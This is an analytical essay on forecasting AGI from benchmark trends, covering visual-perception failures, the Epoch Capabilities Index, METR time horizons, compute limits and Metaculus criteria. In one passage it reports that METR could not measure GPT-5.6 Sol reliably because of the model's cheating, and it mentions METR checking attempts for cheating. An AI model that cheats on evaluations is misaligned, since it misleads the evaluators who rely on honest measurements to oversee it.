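The advantage nearly disappears with a more powerful probe that can compare frames over time. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2 and 76.5% for the original VideoMAE. Every reported score is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests that the test had 51 items and that the two models' scores differed by only one item. These scores are not comparable with the 58%. The scoring rule was probably stricter, because V-JEPA 2 scored about 18% when given a single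 frame, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

General models have improved without switching to JEPA, which is another reason to doubt that progress requires a new architecture. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, scores rose by 27 points on SPACE and 21 on MindCube. In tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, Gemini models also became as good at algebra in pictures as at algebra in words. But these gains mostly involve still images, so they are weaker evidence about physical events in video, where LeCun's argument applies most directly.

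A third possibility is that no architecture can learn to understand the physical world just by watching it. Motamed connects the results to an old debate in cognitive science about whether understanding the world requires acting in it. Children drop and push things to see what happens, but recorded video can't show a model what would have happened if it had intervened. Models such as LeWorldModel learn from actions as well as images, but so far only in simple environments.

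On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than LeCun's. Predicting representations may be a more efficient way to learn how the world behaves, which would matter a great deal for robots. But nobody has shown that it is the only way, and neither approach has come close to human performance on realistic video.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Models also make surprising visual mistakes outside video. One question in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's benchmark from November 2026, shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

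Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanity's First Exam* how they chose the 544 questions. They wrote original questions that each tested one ability, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and it had to be surprising that a leading model would fail them. They then expanded each chosen question into a family of four closely related versions.

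The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the score required consistent answers across repeated tries and related versions of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter score, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

A small error rate would produce a fall of about this size. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting four in a row right is 0.97⁴, or 89%. The five best models also solved every family at least once when they had four attempts, so they could answer the questions, but not consistently.

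Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that models make the mistakes when they process the image, before they reason about it.

The exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions because each original question was selected after at least one model had failed it. The choice of questions can make an even larger difference. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test of 85 visual questions that require looking at an image repeatedly, for instance to count separate regions or follow a path. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 got every question wrong on 11 of the 17 tasks.

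A model can therefore score 98% or 10% on tests that people find similarly easy, depending on which weaknesses the designers looked for. ActiveVision is the better evidence that a large gap remained in the summer of 2026, because people did very well on the same questions. However, it has only five questions per task, and the models it tested have since been replaced.

### When a reasoning failure is a perception failure

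A model that misreads a picture will usually give the wrong answer to a puzzle about it, even if its reasoning is sound. Khoja and Hiscott argue that such misreadings account for most of GPT-5's remaining weakness in reasoning. Their main evidence is that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. This moved them from worse than most people to better than most.

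They also describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged the grids of ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic, and the models' scores fell sharply. A person would barely notice the change, but if each cell becomes a two-by-two block, a model has to process four times as many cells to find the same pattern.

Reka's physics test also supports this argument. Reka put a random number on each of the 120 frames of a video and had models read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them from the video, but all of them when it received the frames as separate images. Qwen3.5-plus recovered none from the video and all from the separate images. A model cannot detect that an object vanished if it never processed the relevant frames. Models also became much better at finding violations when Reka supplied the objects' positions as text.

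*Boosting MLLM Spatial Reasoning with Geometrically Referenced 3D Scene Representations* (2026) reports a similar effect on MindCube, where GPT-5's accuracy rose by 12% when it received a structured three-dimensional description of the scene along with the photographs.

Comparisons like these can exaggerate the role of perception, because the person who writes the description often does part of the reasoning. In a matrix puzzle, the solver may have to notice that the number of dots matters but their exact position doesn't. Someone who describes the image as "three black dots" has already decided what to count. Language models usually receive ARC puzzles as numbers, so a larger grid is also a longer text, and the lower scores on enlarged grids might reflect trouble keeping track of that text.

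Some spatial failures also persist when software does the visual work. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to recognise a three-dimensional object from a different angle. Even with a tool that turned the object step by step and showed it the result, the model scored only between 50% and 62.5%, a failure that better visual perception alone would not have fixed. It mostly used the tool to inspect the object rather than to turn it until it matched. When the model could reset the object to standard views, its score rose as high as 97.5%, because it could then match flat pictures without imagining any rotation.

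A model may also get a visual question right without using the picture. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models more than 3,300 questions about quantities in videos and found that the models relied more on what they remembered about the world than on the video. A model that knows the usual size of a car can give a plausible answer about almost any car. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tries to separate sight from background knowledge by using 2,876 short questions that people can easily answer from the image.

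Poor perception is probably the main cause of the matrix failures and an important cause of the physics failures, though it does not explain all of them. If so, several of GPT-5's missing points share a cause. A model with much better vision could gain points for perception, visual reasoning, scanning, visual working memory and induction at about the same time, so the total score might rise in jumps instead of steadily.

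### Hearing and speed

GPT-5 missed four points for hearing, on its voice, rhythm, musical judgement and speech sounds. One test of speech sounds is to decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott suggested that the points were missing because the large companies had given audio a low priority. Voice models from Sesame AI, a start-up, were far better than those of the leading companies at the time, so better results did not seem to require a new discovery. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to recover most of the missing points.

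GPT-5 was slow with images, sound and a mouse pointer, and Khoja and Hiscott noticed that it also sometimes reasoned at length about questions that needed hardly any thought. Newer models may not need to, since GPT-6 Astra, when it had the adapted harness, did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning turned off as with it on. Trouble reacting to events in a video may be harder to fix, because a model that skips frames could miss a brief flash however quickly it answers.

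## Fitting trends to benchmark scores

The simplest way to estimate a date from test scores is to fit a curve to past scores and extend it until it nears the maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues published two AGI Scores, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 2.4 years, or about 12.5 points a year. A straight line through the two scores would reach 95% in late August 2028.

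The same line passes 100% in January 2029 and keeps rising, but a real score can't exceed 100%. An S-shaped logistic curve levels off instead. The log-odds of the score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), rise at a constant rate on such a curve. They were −0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.28 for GPT-5, a rise of 0.53 a year. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, which the curve reaches in August 2030, five years after GPT-5.

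The choice of curve moves the date by two years, and the data give no basis for choosing because both curves pass exactly through both points. Small differences in grading also move the date. If a grader had given GPT-5 60% instead of 57%, the straight line would reach 95% six months earlier, while a score of 54% would delay it by seven months.

Long-term memory storage is a bigger problem. Both models scored zero in that domain, which caps the total at 90%, but the straight line still passes 90% in March 2028. A logistic curve that levels off at 90% also fits the two scores perfectly, and it never reaches 95%. Neither date is meaningful unless memory storage improves, and we can't predict when it will from two scores of zero.

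A serious forecast needs a longer record. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has built one by combining many benchmarks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has built another by timing people on the tasks it gives to models.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability index, a single scale on which models are placed by combining their results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

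expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare other models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model B scores 90%, which puts B about 22 points above A in capability. B scores only 20% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 14 points above B. Model C scores 60% on the harder benchmark, which puts C about 4 points above its difficulty. C is therefore about 40 points more capable than A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

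Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. The calculation uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so any steady rise in capability over time is a result of the data rather than an assumption.

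The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the scale to chess Elo ratings, which have no maximum.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single number for each model predicted scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The predictions were less accurate where companies had specialised. For example, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involved images.

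### The trend since 2023

The table shows some of the models that had the highest score on the index when they came out, using data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
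| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the index scores of the leading non-reasoning models and another to those of the leading reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Extending the second line gives a score of 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% chance that a new leading model on that date would score between 166 and 176.

Several analyses found that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace rose by 90%, starting in April. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same change, but when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

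Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter check. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, measured how well each predicted later models' results, and repeated the process with one more data point each time. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's, two separate straight lines, one for each kind of model, predicted best. The fourth measure was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, with no acceleration.

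GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted OpenAI's president to announce the AGI era, provided a fair test of the trend because OpenAI released it two days after Epoch AI downloaded its data. The trend line gave a score of 165.3 for that date, with a range of 162 to 171. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166. New results shift every model's score a little, and GPT-5.6 Sol was about a point higher in Lee's figures than in the earlier data. Even allowing for that, Astra was almost exactly on the line.

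### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's measure has units that are easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and they usually get the same instructions and tools as the models.
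2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
3. A model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the attempts for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success for any task length.

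With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026, gives the leading models of September horizons of over 16 hours at 50% reliability and about three hours at 80%. If a model's horizons were exactly 16 and three hours, β would be about 0.83. The curve would then give a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task, and a 99% chance only for tasks of about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The calculation still shows how much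 a horizon depends on the reliability required.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. Its even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on each one varies. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

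From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled about every four months, according to 80,000 Hours. It grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

The two methods give consistent results. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods tested different skills, because programming and mathematics feature heavily in the ECI's benchmarks and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

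Extending the trend gives an estimate of when a model will manage a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The table starts from tasks of 16 hours at 50% reliability in May 2026, the date of METR's latest measurement, and from tasks of three hours at 80% reliability in September.

| Reliability | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | June 2027 | Spring 2028 |
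| 80% | August 2028 | Early 2030 |

The dates are more than two and a half years apart, although every one of them assumes steady exponential growth.

### What happens when the tasks run out

METR may not be able to tell when a model reaches a time horizon of one month. Most tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's estimate for the model was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval covers 11 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

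Metavert also reports that METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and links this to the model's cheating. METR's public page has not been updated since May, so the best-known trend in AI has no reliable measurement for any of the models debated in September. Anyone who extends the trend to December 2026 has to extrapolate the starting point as well as the forecast.

Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. Timing a month-long task takes someone a month, and METR prefers several successful attempts. At the current pace of progress, models might pass the new tasks soon after METR finishes timing them.

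### Why a benchmark can saturate within a year

Scores on one benchmark can jump while underlying capability rises steadily, because the curve relating capability to score is S-shaped. Epoch AI's methodology includes an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
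| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Models improving at 14 points a year would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 11 months on ARC-AGI. The sudden rises on the later ARC-AGI benchmarks are therefore compatible with steady progress, though they may also have other causes.

Scores on a benchmark with a steep curve can rise with little warning, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The later model used tools, so some of the increase may come from search and calculation. Over those 22 months, the ECI trend rose by about 26 points. If the exam had a slope of about 0.13, between those of the two benchmarks in the table, a constant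 trend would predict a rise from 8% to 74%.

A forecaster in January 2025 could not have known that slope. When every model scores near zero, a forecaster can't tell from the scores whether the benchmark is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecast becomes possible once scores reach the steep part of the curve, but by then there may be only a few months left to predict.

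Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score followed three months later.

### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Few people have checked their forecasts against later results, but most of those who did found that AI had improved faster than they predicted. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026, more than three years earlier than predicted.

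Ho and colleagues tested their method by fitting a straight line to the index as it stood in September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that date as the hardest test because it was just before the first reasoning models appeared. Every model that later set a new high on the index was a reasoning model, so the small size of the error is some evidence in favour of the method.

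*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews a forecast of METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The forecast had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would end the year at nearly 80 hours, about twice the 80th percentile. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and we may never know whether the forecast was right, because no tasks are long enough to measure the latest models.

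All three forecasts erred because they relied at least partly on data from before progress sped up. Their errors don't justify adding a correction to every future forecast. The ECI line fitted to reasoning models has predicted well so far, and it would overestimate progress if progress slowed to its pre-2024 pace.

### The choice of curve

Extending a trend means assuming a shape for it, and the shape matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on its data up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the others. A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite on a particular date, so fitting one assumes in advance that there will be a singularity.

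METR also considered a logistic curve, which would allow for growth to level off, but found no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If time horizons were going to level off at 1,600 hours, a model at 16 hours would be 1% of the way there, and the horizon would still be growing at 99% of the exponential rate. That difference is too small to detect in measurements whose upper and lower limits differ by a factor of six. The absence of a slowdown is therefore good evidence against a ceiling close to current performance, but almost no evidence about a distant one.

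Epoch AI compared eight curves and reached a similar result. Two straight lines made the best predictions overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth. Its main test covered predictions only six months ahead. The curves agree well enough over that period for a forecast to be useful, but success at six months doesn't show that any of them will hold for five years.

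The choice of data points can also create a trend. Companies release models more often than they used to. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values instead of individual models, and still found the acceleration.

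### Benchmarks that happen to be moving

A more serious objection is that these trends come from the abilities improving fastest. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error on huge numbers of problems because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

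The ECI's formula makes the problem worse for abilities that models lack entirely. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the formula gives the benchmark a very high difficulty rating and doesn't lower any model's capability score. If Epoch AI added a test of memory storage that all current models failed, the index would hardly change and its upward trend would continue, even though the models lacked that ability.

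Other features of the index depend on choices unrelated to AI. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. The set of benchmarks also changes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven new benchmarks for the index. A single overall score also hides differences between models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

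Companies could also report only their best results or train their models for the tests. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective reporting by running many evaluations itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards. It has no similar way to correct for training aimed at the tests, and says the index may overestimate some models as a result.

There is still a reasonable case for combining benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested how well the index predicted METR's time horizons for models they had left out of the fit. It accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. The index evidently reflects something the benchmarks share, at least within technical work.

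METR also found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's time horizon is a hundredth of software's, it is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach software's current level in about 27 months at one doubling every four months, or in nearly four years at one every seven. This calculation applies only to abilities that are already growing, so it can't be used to predict when one that remains at zero will improve.

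### No agreed finishing line

Even a perfect trend can't date AGI without a score that marks AGI, and neither measure has one. The ECI trend line reaches 180 in September 2027 and 200 in February 2029. Nobody has given a good reason to treat either score as the threshold for AGI, and the choice between them moves the date by 17 months.

METR warns against reading even an eight-hour time horizon as the ability to do a day of someone's job, which makes it harder to use a longer horizon, such as a month or a year of work, as a threshold for general intelligence. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times are closer to new hires than to experienced staff who know the project. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that lead the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard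 for its own employees.

One way to set a threshold is to put people on the same scale as models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) does this after splitting the index into four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) and older question-and-answer tests. By summer 2026, models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic capabilities. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts, and would pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend continued in a straight line.

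This is much closer to a forecast of AGI than a single line on the ECI, because it gives each ability its own human baseline and date. But it is fragile, because four of the researchers' ten runs of the statistical model reached a different solution that placed the human groups elsewhere on the scale, which moved the crossing dates by anywhere from a few months to years. The four abilities also don't include memory across sessions.

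### Whether computing power, money and data can keep growing

Trends in scores result from trends in what companies put into AI. If growth in those inputs slows, a curve fitted to past scores will overestimate future scores. There are good reasons to expect growth in some of the inputs to slow around the end of the decade.

80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power available for training and running AI triples each year. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so their production can't keep growing by displacing phone chips. Further growth requires new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML can make. In a pessimistic case, chip production would grow by 20% a year from 2029 and chips would improve by 30% a year, so total computing power would grow by roughly 50% a year. A hundredfold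 increase, which takes just over four years at the current rate, would then take about eleven. Electricity is also a limit, because AI chips may use 4% of the US supply by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%.

Spending has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing was nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing fourfold each year. Three more years at that pace would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. Revenue might grow enough to pay for this, but only if models become far more useful, which is part of what the forecast is meant to predict.

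Data looks like less of a constraint than it did in 2024, because companies can now train models on earlier models' automatically checked solutions to mathematics problems and ARC-style puzzles. This works best where answers are easy to check, so a shortage of data could still hold back progress in law or management.

The recent acceleration may also include a one-off gain. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies quickly raised their spending on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, from almost nothing to a great deal. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of total training spending, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. 80,000 Hours says that reinforcement learning already accounts for most training computation, so the slowdown should have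 begun if the argument is right. GPT-6 Astra's position on the ECI line is some evidence that it had not begun by September.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms

The effect of a shortage of chips depends on how much of the progress came from chips in the first place. Ho and colleagues estimate this by assuming that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the gain in capability from using more of them, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They find k by comparing large and small versions of Meta's Llama models, which share the same algorithms and data. They then calculate how fast b has risen among the leading models.

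On the paper's original scale, capability rose by 0.55 units a year and b rose by 0.30, so progress would have continued at a little over half its pace if training computation had stopped growing. This rise in b means that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year, since e^(0.297/0.168) is close to 6. The estimate ranges from no reduction to a factor of 50 because the three generations of Llama models gave quite different values of k.

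Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their computation have typically been too high.

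If so, the sixfold estimate may be too low. When outsiders overestimate F for a recent model, they attribute to computation some gains that came from algorithms. A tenfold overestimate would lower b by 0.39, which is more than a year of algorithmic progress. The figures behind Kaplan's statement are not public, but Anthropic knows how much computation its models used, while outside researchers have to guess.

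When much of the progress comes from better algorithms, a chip shortage would slow the trend less, but it could still slow it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. New ideas also tend to get harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and 80,000 Hours expects the supply of researchers to tighten in the early 2030s unless AI can do their work.

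### AI doing AI research

If AI starts to do AI research, curves fitted to past scores could greatly underestimate future progress. Models are strongest at coding and mathematics, which are also a large part of AI research, so better models could speed up the research that produces their successors. 80,000 Hours thinks this loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

Some acceleration may already be under way. Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. The estimate included models that Anthropic had not released, so it can't be checked against the public ECI. Models released up to September showed no jump above the ECI trend.

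Doubling research speed at one company need not double the pace of the whole field, and even fully automating research might not lead to explosive progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on running research in parallel could delay a singularity after AI has taken over the work. If each experiment depends on the previous one's result, adding a million researchers can't finish the sequence much sooner.

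An acceleration in the progress of released models should be detectable fairly quickly. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, although detection could take several times longer with noisier data. Because the false alarm rate was 38%, a detection would be a reason to look for other evidence before revising the trend.

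## Forecasts made by judgement

When scores for an ability have stayed at zero, a curve fitted to them can't show when they will begin to rise, but a forecaster can at least consider what a solution would involve and how quickly researchers solved similar problems. These judgements are harder to check than a trend line, so it matters how the forecasters reasoned and how accurate they have been before.

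### Khoja's argument from the missing abilities

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott examined the domains in which GPT-5 had lost points and asked how large an advance would be needed to recover them. They use three categories. Business-as-usual engineering improves models gradually. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" changes the whole field, like the introduction of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

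Their argument has four steps:

1. A model with an AGI Score of 95% would have closed nearly all the gaps between GPT-5 and a well-educated adult.
2. Business-as-usual engineering can close every large gap except long-term memory storage.
3. Memory storage needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift, because researchers already have ideas that come close to a solution.
4. The leading companies are putting a lot of attention and money into memory, so the breakthrough could come within a few years.

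Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will have released such a model by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The table compares the reasoning for each gap with later evidence.

| Ability | Points GPT-5 missed | Reasoning in October 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3 | Models mostly misread the pictures | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Vision | 6 | Scores on spatial tests were rising fast | Large gains on still images, but GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% on ActiveVision |
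| Working memory | 6 | Sound and images should follow text | Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by about 8 points on MindCube-Tiny |
| Hearing | 4 | Companies had given it low priority | Little direct evidence |
| Speed | 7 | Models get faster every year | Little direct evidence |
| Memory retrieval | 6 | Claude models already made up fewer facts | Gemini 4 Argon gave false answers to about 2% of questions on a similar test |
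| Memory storage | 10 | Needs a standard breakthrough | Products save text, but no leading company has confirmed a model that learns in use |

The second step has held up well for reasoning and memory retrieval, where ordinary new releases brought large improvements, but it is less certain for vision.

Even if each gap is likely to close by a given date, the chance that all of them will is much lower. If each of the six "ordinary" gaps had an independent 90% chance of closing by the end of 2028, the chance of closing all six would be 53%, without counting memory storage. The true figure should be higher, because better vision would help with several gaps at once and a model can miss a few points and still reach 95%. Khoja gave no probabilities for the separate gaps, so we can't tell how much the forecast allows for this.

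The third step is the weakest. People could recognise reasoning models as a standard breakthrough only after OpenAI had built one. Khoja and Hiscott estimate the size of a discovery that nobody has made, and they don't estimate how often such discoveries happen.

A survey from around the same time by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, policy staff and people in industry, offers some support. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts what share of their panel would consider various weaknesses of AI serious at the end of 2030. The median answer was 20% for long-term memory and 55% for metacognition, which many panellists who explained their forecasts grouped with continual learning. They apparently thought that keeping information would be easier than learning new skills without supervision. Most of the battery's storage points are for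 keeping information, so a model could plausibly earn them while still being much worse than a person at learning a job.

The 95% threshold also makes the forecast sensitive to whether a grader counts saved text as memory. A model can miss only five points, so it needs at least five for storage even if it gets everything else right. Saved text could earn those points, but Khoja and Hiscott would probably not count it, since they want a dedicated memory system.

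Khoja's two probabilities imply a roughly one in five chance each year that a model will pass, until the end of 2028. If none has passed by then, the chance rises to more than one in three in both 2029 and 2030. When Khoja and Hiscott's essay was later reshared, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he left both probabilities unchanged.

### Metaculus and its two lists of tests

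Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, avoids arguments about the meaning of AGI by listing tests. It has two popular questions, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and one about the first "general" system. For the weaker question, a single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for text conversation
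- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

Current models very likely have the ability required for the pronoun test, since GPT-5 already got full marks for reading, and they are good enough at mathematics for the SAT. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition on training data. In the Turing test, a judge could expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that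 models can learn new games quickly, but those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time.

The stronger question has a harder list, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for its own prediction market. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
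- average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer

Today's models can probably pass the programming test and reach the required MMLU average. The minimum score for every subject is stricter, because errors in one subject's answer key could make a system that knew everything fail. The February 2026 copy of the Metaculus question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has no such minimum. The model car task is the clearest obstacle, though it is irrelevant to AGI in the purely cognitive sense.

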